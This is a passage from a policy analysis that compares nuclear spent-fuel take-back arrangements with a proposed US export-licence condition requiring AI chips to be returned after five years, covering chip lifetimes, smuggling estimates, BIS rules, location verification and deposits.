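| 80 years, including the whole final core | about 1,860 tonnes | about 3,720 tonnes |

The third row is higher than the second because the last discharge removes all 163 assemblies from the reactor. The 534-kilogram figure probably includes the oxygen in the uranium oxide. Operators of storage sites and reprocessing plants usually count only the uranium, which would make the totals about 12 per cent lower.

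In 2018 Rosatom was storing 3,360 tonnes of Ukrainian spent fuel in Russia, more than Rooppur will produce in sixty years. But the space available for Rooppur's fuel will depend on what else arrives, including spent fuel from Russia's own reactors.

Reprocessing is the harder part of the promise. In 2005 Mayak was reprocessing at most 150 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and Rooppur alone would have taken up almost a third of that. The 90 tonnes expected each year from Akkuyu, if Turkey sends its fuel, and the 20 from Bushehr would have taken up the rest.

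Reprocessing was another obstacle. Slivyak objected in 2011 that Russia had no plant able to reprocess fuel from the VVER-1000, the model then planned for Rooppur, and Bilezikçi Pekar found in 2014 that it had none for the VVER-1200 either. Russian law allowed imports of spent fuel for reprocessing, with storage beforehand only to let it cool. Slivyak concluded that, without a suitable plant, Russia would really be importing the fuel for very long-term storage. A physics professor at Fordham University wrote in The Daily Star that if Russia accepted the fuel for storage, Bangladesh would have to choose at the end of the contract between taking it back, paying for more storage and agreeing to reprocessing.

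Osman replied in 2016 that Russia had changed its law and that Putin had given Hasina his word. The agreement signed the following year better answers the complaint that the promise was only verbal. It does not answer Slivyak's technical objection, because it does not add reprocessing capacity. But that objection describes Russia's capacity more than a decade ago, and Russia does not need to reprocess any Rooppur fuel until well after the fuel arrives. If the reprocessing is late, as it was for Ukraine's fuel, the spent fuel will stay in Siberia. That would be acceptable to Bangladesh, provided that the contract does not make it pay for the extra years of storage or take the fuel back.

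### The earliest possible return

Rooppur has no spent fuel to return yet. Operators finished loading fuel into the first reactor in May 2026, and it reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 11 October, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear fuel delivered for Bangladesh's second unit* (2026). In November the reactor sent power to the grid in two test runs, the longer lasting 31 hours.

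The first refuelling will follow an initial one-year cycle, so the first spent fuel should leave the reactor in late 2027, or in 2028 if testing goes slowly. The 48 fresh assemblies for that refuelling are already in Bangladesh, according to *Rooppur receives last 12 fuel assemblies, completing two-year stock for plant* (2026). If the operators replace assemblies one for one, they will remove about 26 tonnes of spent fuel, slightly more than Finland's average shipment to Mayak.

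The date of the first return depends on how long the fuel must cool. The two years usual in the early Soviet system would allow a shipment in late 2029, while the five-year minimum in Hungary's 2004 protocol would delay it until at least late 2032. The early 2030s are the more realistic guess, because the two sides also need to agree a price, obtain containers and choose a route. The latest fresh fuel travelled by cargo plane and then by road, but spent fuel will probably have to go by sea because its containers weigh about 150 tonnes. None of the officials' summaries gives a date for the first shipment or a deadline for later ones, so Bangladesh would find it hard to show that Russia was late.

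The agreement has outlasted the government that signed it. Hasina resigned in August 2024 after a student-led uprising, an interim government promised to continue the project, and a government led by the Bangladesh Nationalist Party took office in February 2026. The World Nuclear Association's country profile, updated that November, still says all the used fuel is to go to Russia. This is some evidence for putting such a promise in a treaty, though keeping the promise has not yet burdened either side.

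Russia has good commercial reasons to honour the return agreement at first. Bangladesh is due to start repaying the loan's principal in September 2028, and in October 2026 Likhachev said that Rosatom was discussing more large reactors at Rooppur. Those orders may never come, since Bangladesh's energy minister said in July that the country would not pursue any more large plants. If repayment takes the eighteen years the original terms imply, Bangladesh will have repaid the debt by about 2046, when the first reactor should have another forty years to run.

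## How danger, value and traceability change over the life of a chip

Reactor fuel is spent when it can no longer sustain the chain reaction, but an AI chip has no such end point. It calculates as fast in its sixth year as in its first, and its owner chooses when to stop using it. A licence's definition of end of life would therefore determine how easily a holder could delay returning the chip and how much would be left to recover.

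### Four possible ends of life

| Definition | When the chip falls due | How a holder could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure | It stops working and nobody can repair it | Repair it, run it gently, or keep it as an untested spare |
| Accounting depreciation | Its value in the owner's accounts reaches zero | Adopt a longer estimate of its useful life |
| Removal from the data centre | The owner takes it out of service | Leave it in the rack on light work |
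| Fixed date | A set number of years after delivery | Ask for an extension, or return it late |

Modern AI chips rarely fail outright in their first years. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of the 448 A100s, a model from 2020, in 895 days, and two of the 608 newer H100s in 146 days. That is about 0.4 per cent of the A100s and 0.8 per cent of the H100s a year. Even at the higher rate, 96 chips in 100 would work after five years. However, the H100 rate is based on only two replacements over a short period. Delta's chips were also in use only about half the time, so a busy commercial data centre may wear them out faster.

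*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on a much worse record, that of Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That record looks like an exception, because the replacements that engineers installed in 2017 lasted longer and the laboratory's later GPUs did far better. According to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, the laboratory ran 27,756 V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them ever had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

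According to Zeoli, the failure rate of 9 per cent a year that critics of the industry often quote comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model and counts interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. On the Delta supercomputer, the A100s logged 14,821 critical errors but needed only four replacements. A licence that required chips to be returned when they fail would have to define failure carefully, and the supplier would mostly get back dead chips. A holder could also report a working chip as dead and keep it.

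Accounting depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over its useful life, which the owner estimates and can revise. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened their estimates for servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. Oracle went from five years to six, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. Usvyatsky (2025) reports in *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* that Amazon then cut its estimate for some servers back to five years from January 2025. Amazon gave the rapid pace of AI as its reason, but Meta, facing the same pace, extended its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, according to The Dig.

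Meta's extension reduced its depreciation expense by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. Companies already have a strong reason to prefer long depreciation periods, and a duty to return fully depreciated chips would give them another. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, and estimates that the longer schedules could inflate the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answers that four to six years matches how long its customers use the chips, the National Law Review reports. Fortune (2026) sets out a case close to Burry's, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs, including the cost of buying it. Both sides are arguing about profit, and a chip that has lost money can still run.

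Removal from the data centre is the closest equivalent to unloading a reactor. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after the model's launch, Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, and both dropped the older K80 after about seven. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about three years as the typical time before a data centre retires its GPUs, in line with the warranty. Both can be right, because some owners sell early and the buyers keep using the chips. A licence would have to specify whether such a sale counts as removal. If it doesn't, removal could come many years after launch. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

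A fixed date is the only one of these definitions that the holder cannot change alone and that an outsider can check against a sales record. The holder might still return the chips late, but everyone would know, whereas no one can say with confidence whether the fuel at Bushehr is overdue. The drawback is that the holder has to give up chips that still work and earn money.

### When a chip matters most

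Reactor fuel becomes a plutonium risk only after use, and it remains one long after most of its radiation has faded. A spent fuel take-back clause therefore removes the fuel near the start of its dangerous period.

A chip returned after use comes back near the end of the period when it matters most. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a common measure for AI work, doubles every 1.43 years. On that trend, a chip that was the fastest available when new has 62 per cent of the newest model's speed after one year, 23 per cent after three and 9 per cent after five. If a chip's importance to security is proportional to its relative speed, about three-quarters of that importance falls in the first three years and nine-tenths in the first five, so a buyer who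 returned every chip after five years would already have had nearly all the strategic benefit.

Sales shift to newer chips about as quickly. By January 2026 Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300 and less than a tenth from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

A good reply to this argument is that old chips may be weak individually, but owners have so many that together they still supply a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, made up 87 per cent of all Nvidia computing power at the end of 2022 and 21 per cent at the end of 2024. Its share fell because Nvidia sold so many newer chips. The total computing power of the Ampere chips rose slightly over those two years, and by the end it equalled that of roughly 800,000 H100s (assuming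 Epoch AI counted 16-bit operations).

That is more than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, on the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). To add up different models, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. It notes that real performance can differ from the specifications.

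Old chips' share of the world's AI computing power shrinks quickly while sales grow. The computing power that companies buy each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chips had been retired, chips more than three years old would supply about 6 per cent of the total, and those more than five years old about 1 per cent. But a small share of the world's stock can be a large share of one country's. For example, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world total but roughly a third of China's.

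The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. It argues that selling China Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, would significantly erode that lead, even though the design was already about three years old. The argument is about newly made Hoppers, but used ones do the same calculations.

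How much an old chip matters also depends on what a government fears. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, the chip matters less every year, because what counts is its speed relative to newer chips. A government that fears a particular use, such as running a model that helps someone build a weapon, has no less reason to worry as the chip ages and may have more, because better models can run on old hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download are keeping older Nvidia GPUs useful. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, so it has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. Either way there is a case for collecting old chips in bulk, although this can't undo whatever they were used for in their first five years.

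### Ten thousand old chips

Suppose a licence now requires a foreign company to return 10,000 A100s it bought in 2021. Cao and colleagues provide specifications and test results for the A100 and the B200, a recent Nvidia chip, that can be used to work out how many B200s would replace the old cluster. The tests measure how many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, the chips produce each second when running two models of different sizes.

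| Measure | A100 (80 GB) | B200 | B200s equal to 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 312 | 2,250 | about 1,390 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 1,555 | 8,000 | about 1,940 |
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters), tokens a second on one chip | 12,451 | 62,651 | about 1,990 |
| Larger model (70 billion parameters), tokens a second on eight chips | 8,642 | 37,045 | about 2,330 |

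In actual use, each A100 does between a fifth and a quarter of the work of a B200. The old cluster looks weakest when compared on arithmetic speed alone, partly because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The tests probably understate the A100, because the B200 ran a later version of the software. Taking back the cluster would remove the equivalent of about 2,000 recent chips, which is well worth doing. The general trend of doubling every 1.43 years would have predicted only about 890, but that figure compares the cluster with the newest model, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after the B200's.

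At Chinese electricity prices, power for an A100 system costs about 2.4 times as much per token as power for a B200 system on the larger model. A company short of electricity might replace its A100s for that reason alone, but a government short of chips could pay for the extra electricity.

Three more years make a much bigger difference. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a chip released in 2018. On paper, the cluster has the arithmetic speed of about seven B200s, but it did the work of 3.6 on the smaller model and only about a third of one on the larger. Each V100 in this cluster has 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to write its own software to spread the larger model over as many as 80 chips. For large models, a cluster of very old chips can do less than its specifications suggest.

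### What a used chip is worth to its holder

At the prices Bulgaria and Ukraine paid Russia, getting rid of a typical spent fuel assembly costs about $290,000 to $550,000, whereas nobody has to pay to get rid of a five-year-old AI chip.

Cao and colleagues tracked second-hand prices on eBay. A 40-gigabyte A100 cost $12,000 at its launch in 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026. The curve they fitted to its prices implies about $5,000 at five years old, though it rests on few data points. The 80-gigabyte version still fetched $5,800. An H100 cost about $32,000 new in 2024 and $18,500 second-hand two years later. The V100 is further along in its decline. Its price fell from $10,000 at launch to about $200 by 2024, and to $60 by March 2026 for buyers who took a batch.

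Even the $60 chips were usable. The team tested its V100s before installing them, rejected unsuitable ones and kept about 10 per cent more than it needed. The cluster had 58 incidents in a year of continuous operation, and resets fixed 50 of them. Only one of the other eight was a GPU failure. The rest were failures of processors and network cards, which the operators could replace.

A holder can also rent chips out. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli reports that the going rate in 2026 was $1.02 to $1.58, with power and space costing about 40 cents. At 70 per cent use, that would leave the owner $3,800 to $7,200 a year per chip. A second-hand A100 costs no more than about a year of that income, which suggests that the 40 cents leaves out large costs, such as the rest of the server and the staff. But an owner who has already paid for all of that has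 good reason to keep the chips running.

Chip rents also do not fall steadily. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The hourly rate on a one-year contract was down to $1.70 by October 2025, but a shortage had raised it to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. CoreWeave's chief executive has said that when one contract for H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price. Swings like these would make it hard to set a deposit years in advance.

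The supplier's duty to accept spent fuel was usually harder to uphold than the buyer's duty to return it, because buyers wanted the fuel gone. With chips, the difficulty would be getting buyers to return them. A holder of five-year-old chips would be giving up working equipment, and might make more money by selling it to a buyer subject to export controls. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Once the chips were eight years old, the holder would probably return them without complaint, but a government would have little reason to want them.

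### Counting fuel and counting chips

Reactors discharge the equivalent of some 23,000 fuel assemblies a year, each about four metres long and dangerously radioactive. IAEA inspectors count them. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to Cao and colleagues. The silicon in an H100 covers about eight square centimetres, and no international body counts the finished chips. Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers includes a college student with six chips.

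Taking back chips has the advantage that small losses hardly matter, whereas two missing fuel assemblies could be enough for a bomb. A government that recovered 98 per cent of a shipment of chips would have achieved almost everything it wanted. Its concern is losing thousands of chips, and losses on that scale have already happened.

| Estimate of smuggling into China | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
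|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

As part of its research, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for single cards about 400. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

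Epoch AI combined two methods. For diversion, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for error and scaled it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is discovered but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Its central estimate was about 530,000. For resale, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one handles, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000.

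The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale method also borrows from CNAS. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and neither is proven. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but if the same proportion of a VVER-1200 reactor's fuel were missing, inspectors would be looking for about 60 of its 163 assemblies.

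Customs records also suggest smuggling, independently of the dealers and the indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Large-scale smuggling is therefore very likely, though its size is uncertain by a factor of five. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government will not know how China is using such chips unless sellers must check who their customers are.

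The best-documented diversions happened very soon after the sale. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. According to the indictment, the front company had no room to store or use as many servers as it was ordering, so most were apparently bound for China when it ordered them. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Both cases included B200s, which were probably only a few months old, since Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips shows none of that generation by the end of 2024.

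A few of the alleged cases involved A100s, which may have been second-hand, and investigators could be missing a less visible trade in older chips. But a duty to return chips after five years would not have exposed the known diversions until about 2030. To find them while the chips still mattered, officials would have needed serial-number records or location checks in the first few months.

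## How an export licence could require the return of chips

BIS can attach a return condition only to an export that needs a licence, and many AI chip sales don't need one. As of late 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send the most capable chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They also need one to supply these chips to any company, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

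A buyer in Germany, Japan or India normally falls outside these rules. So does an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, because exporters selling to US-headquartered companies in the five newly added countries only have to report the sale. In both cases there is no licence that could include a return condition.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed most of this gap by requiring a licence worldwide. Industry and several allies protested, and the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. A government that wanted every exported chip back would first have to revive a worldwide licence requirement, which would probably be harder than drafting the return condition.

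### The conditions BIS attaches now

The January 2026 rule on chips for China shows how much BIS is willing to ask of an exporter. It covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must make nine certifications (Federal Register, 2026). Several protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay their orders. The computing power of a given model shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so China and Macau can get at most a third of the combined total.

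Other certifications concern the buyer. The chips must not be for military or weapons use, and the buyer must have physical security and a procedure for screening its own customers. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to give undisclosed users models trained on the chips. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

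None of the nine certifications covers what happens to the chips after the buyer has finished with them. But the limits on remote users and trained models apply for as long as the buyer runs the chips, so a duty that lasts for years after the sale would not be new. The rule also keeps a presumption of denial for transfers within China, so a Chinese company that bought H200s legally would need a licence to sell them to another Chinese company, and BIS would probably refuse it. A return condition would at least give the company a lawful way to dispose of them.

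A return condition may matter most outside China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider et al., 2026) reports that the Chinese government has told companies it will not approve H200 imports except in special cases, such as for research institutions. If that policy lasts, BIS will license few chips for China, and a return condition would apply mainly to buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Brazil.

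The November rule binds people who took no part in the original sale. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, in any country, will provide companies from arms-embargoed countries with computing power equivalent to about 760 H100s or more. If a data centre starts providing that much after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. BIS therefore already claims the power to impose duties on later holders, which any return condition would need once chips had changed hands.

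BIS appears to have the legal authority to make the return of chips a licence condition. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, of the Institute for Progress, writes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to set conditions for export licences. Burga wants BIS to let exporters sell more chips to less trusted countries if the chips have security features, such as a way of checking their location. The proposal was designed to fit the AI Diffusion Rule and does not cover returning chips. But BIS could encourage returns in the same way, by offering faster approval or a larger quota to buyers who agree to them.

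### Exports that already have to come back

American law already requires the return of some exports, under rules that set time limits and penalties.

| Existing tool | What must come back | Time limit | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's exception for temporary exports | Tools, exhibition goods and similar items, unless consumed or destroyed in normal use | One year, unless BIS agrees to more | A violation of export law |
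| BIS's exception for replacements | The defective item, unless the owner destroys it | Before the replacement ships, or promptly after | A violation of export law |
| State Department licence for temporary arms exports | Unclassified defence equipment | Less than four years | A violation of arms export law |
| Lease of US military equipment to a foreign government | The leased equipment | Five years at most, plus time for major refurbishment | The foreign government pays for what is lost or destroyed |

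Wilful violations of either export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The arms licence is valid only if ownership doesn't change while the equipment is abroad. The lease also lets the president end it at any time and demand the equipment back immediately. Both rules are easier to enforce than a take-back clause would be, because the foreign user never owned the item and can't claim to be losing its property.

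The replacement exception is a closer model, although it covers a much smaller problem. The exporter must make sure that the defective part is returned or destroyed, even though the foreign customer owns it. The customer has little reason to object, because it gets a working part in exchange for a broken one. A licence condition for AI chips would require the customer to give up a working chip, and the customer might get only its deposit back in return.

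### A draft condition

The draft below combines these tools with the eight terms of a take-back clause. It assumes an ordinary sale to a company that needs a licence.

| Term | Draft condition |
|---|---|
| Duty to return | The holder returns every chip on the licence's list of serial numbers, or has it destroyed in front of an approved witness |
| Duty to accept | The exporter accepts every listed chip, working or not, and names a substitute in case it closes |
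| Ownership | The buyer owns the chip, the exporter registers a claim on it at the sale, and title returns to the exporter on receipt |
| Event that makes return due | Five years after delivery, whatever the chip's condition |
| Deadline | 90 days after that date, with one extension if BIS agrees in writing |
| Who pays | The holder pays to remove the chips; the exporter pays for transport and testing and includes the cost in the sale price |
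| What is left | The exporter may refurbish and resell the chips where export rules allow, and must destroy the rest |
| Remedy for breach | The holder loses the deposit on each missing chip, and BIS may refuse it new ones; if the exporter refuses the chips, the holder gets its deposit back and the exporter pays for their destruction |

A fixed date is best because the holder can't postpone it on its own. Five years is a working figure that matches the longest normal lease of military equipment and is close to the period over which large cloud companies depreciate their servers. A shorter term would recover more of a chip's strategic value, but buyers would resist it more. The term should run from the delivery date the seller recorded, because many chips go straight from Asian factories to the customer without passing through an American port. BIS licences usually last four years, so the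 condition must also say that it continues after the licence expires.

Labels with serial numbers are easy to swap, but newer chips can prove their identity electronically. The exporter should record that identity at the sale and check it on return. The condition should cover the chip and the board it is mounted on but leave the server's disks with the holder. The memory on an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so the holder could return the chips without handing over its data.

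On-site destruction would suit broken chips and holders in remote places, but a trustworthy witness has to be present. The January rule describes a laboratory that would be suitable, with its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. BIS would have to let the laboratory work abroad, because the current rule requires testing on American soil. The laboratory would also have to check each chip's identity before it is shredded, or a holder could destroy cheap old chips and sell the listed ones.

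Taking back chips would burden the exporter much less than taking back spent fuel did, but the exporter may be a small server company that has closed by the time the chips are due for return. The chip's designer would be a sensible substitute.

Resale should be possible, because a ban would push unwanted chips onto the black market. The buyer would sign the return condition, take over the deposit and return the chips by the original date. BIS's rules already make the licence holder responsible for informing the people bound by a condition in writing, and a licence can require them to sign an acknowledgement.

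Return is harder to secure if the buyer goes bankrupt. Many countries' insolvency laws disregard a clause that takes effect only because the company has failed, so a promise that title will return to the exporter on bankruptcy might be worthless. A claim that the exporter registers at the sale is more likely to be enforced, but it will compete with the banks' claims. Lenders accept AI chips as collateral, but they will lend less against chips that must be returned after five years, and buyers would bear that cost from the first day.

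### How location checks would reveal a missing chip

Location verification could reveal a missing chip years before its return date. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be on Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

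Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a nearby position, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer for it. Burga thinks this would be very difficult for thousands of chips at once. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

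Suppose a licence covers 10,000 chips and 9,700 of them send a signal from the right place each month. The other 300 may have failed, or the owner may have switched them off, put them in storage or sold them. The signals don't show which, but an inspector can use them to work out which serial numbers to ask for. When the return date comes, BIS can compare the exporter's receipts with each chip's last signal. An unreturned chip that is still signalling from the data centre is just late, but one that stopped signalling in its second year may be in another country.

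A system like this needs someone to know where every chip is supposed to be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving that job to a single body, which would keep it even if a chip changed hands several times. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The study favours signals backed by physical inspections and concludes that they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

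Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". Its recommended system includes inspections, which probably explains some of the difference.

Congress may soon make some form of verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. In July 2026 supporters moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first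 time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors needed no further approvals after his, and the final text was due within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects look good, but as of 5 December 2026 it was not law.

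The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, but his account is easier to believe because Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data, as Transformer reports.

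How much the Act would help a return condition depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence, and notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. A company's written assurance, which the bill would also allow, would be even weaker than periodic audits.

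The Act would not disable a missing chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of the same name, quotes a provision that the bill may not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Burga describes a stronger option, a chip that needs a renewable electronic licence and slows down when the licence lapses. This would largely replace physical return, since a chip with a lapsed licence would be of little use to anyone. But foreign buyers would have good reason to fear that the US government could turn off their data centres, and the technology may take years to develop securely.

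If the defence bill passes in December 2026 and the department uses the full year, the requirement will apply from late 2027. With a five-year term, the first chips covered by both rules would be due for return in late 2032.

### Leasing and hosting

A supplier that never sells the chip doesn't need a buyer to give up its property.

| | Sale with a return condition | Lease | Hosting by the supplier |
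|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip | The buyer | The supplier | The supplier |
| Who has it | The buyer | The customer | The supplier |
| How the customer's use ends | The buyer sends the chip back | The customer sends the chip back | The supplier closes the account |
| Main weakness | The buyer may keep or sell it | The customer may keep it | The supplier may not know who is really using it |

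Leasing gives the supplier a stronger legal claim to the chip, but the supplier has to finance it. Burga values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, and a supplier that leased them out would wait years to recover that sum. Courts may also treat a lease as a sale. Under American commercial law, a lease that the customer can't cancel and that lasts for the rest of an item's economic life counts as a sale on credit. A five-year lease of a chip that can earn money for eight or nine years should still count as a lease, but a court in the customer's country would probably decide the question under its own law.

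Hosting gives the supplier much more control than a return condition does. The customer sends its work over a network to chips in the supplier's data centre, and the supplier can cut the customer off in minutes. If the data centre is in the United States, the chips never leave the country. The supplier has this control from the first day, when the chips matter most, whereas a return condition takes effect after five years.

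The weakness of hosting is that a hostile user can still use the chips remotely. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies from arms-embargoed countries could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The November rule restricts this, and the host now has to find out who owns its customers.

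The exemption for American companies in the five newly added countries already favours hosting, because a US cloud company in Malaysia can get chips without the licence a Malaysian company would need. As at Akkuyu, though, the owner's nationality doesn't create a duty to take anything home. If the American company wanted to sell its retired chips to a non-American buyer in Malaysia, it would need a licence, and BIS could attach a return condition to that licence.

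Many governments want AI chips of their own so that no foreign company can cut them off. Hosting can't give them that protection. A sale with a return condition is a reasonable compromise that leaves the buyer in control of the chips for five years.

### Deposits and the ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application, so a deposit that BIS collected itself would be open to challenge, even if BIS promised to refund it. The US Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports, and a court might treat a deposit as such a tax if the government kept it.

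A deposit that the buyer pays to the seller should avoid both problems, because it is a term of a private contract and the government receives nothing. BIS would require only that the contract include it. No court seems to have ruled on such an arrangement, so some risk remains, especially if BIS set the amount.

A seller that holds the deposit profits from the breach it is supposed to prevent, because when a chip doesn't come back, the seller keeps the money and avoids the cost of collecting the chip. A bank could hold the deposit instead and release it when an independent laboratory confirmed the return. Forfeited deposits could pay for inspections, although the more a public programme depended on that money, the more the deposit would look like a fee.

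The government already has a way to raise money from licensed chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would receive 25 per cent from sales of H200s to China. The following month the government imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, and the new export rule required chips for China to come to the United States for testing. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that the tariff would presumably apply to foreign-made chips on entry. The charge is therefore formally on an import, and the legal limits on charging for exports may well explain why the chips are routed through the United States.

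### Reaching a foreign holder five years later

BIS can fine an American exporter, but a foreign company with no American assets can ignore a fine. For the 1,700 H100s that Burga prices at $42.5 million, the maximum civil penalty would be $85 million if officials based it on the original sale. That would worry a large cloud company but mean little to a shell company. Burga notes that smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours for a few thousand dollars. Such a company may also have dissolved long before the chips are due back.

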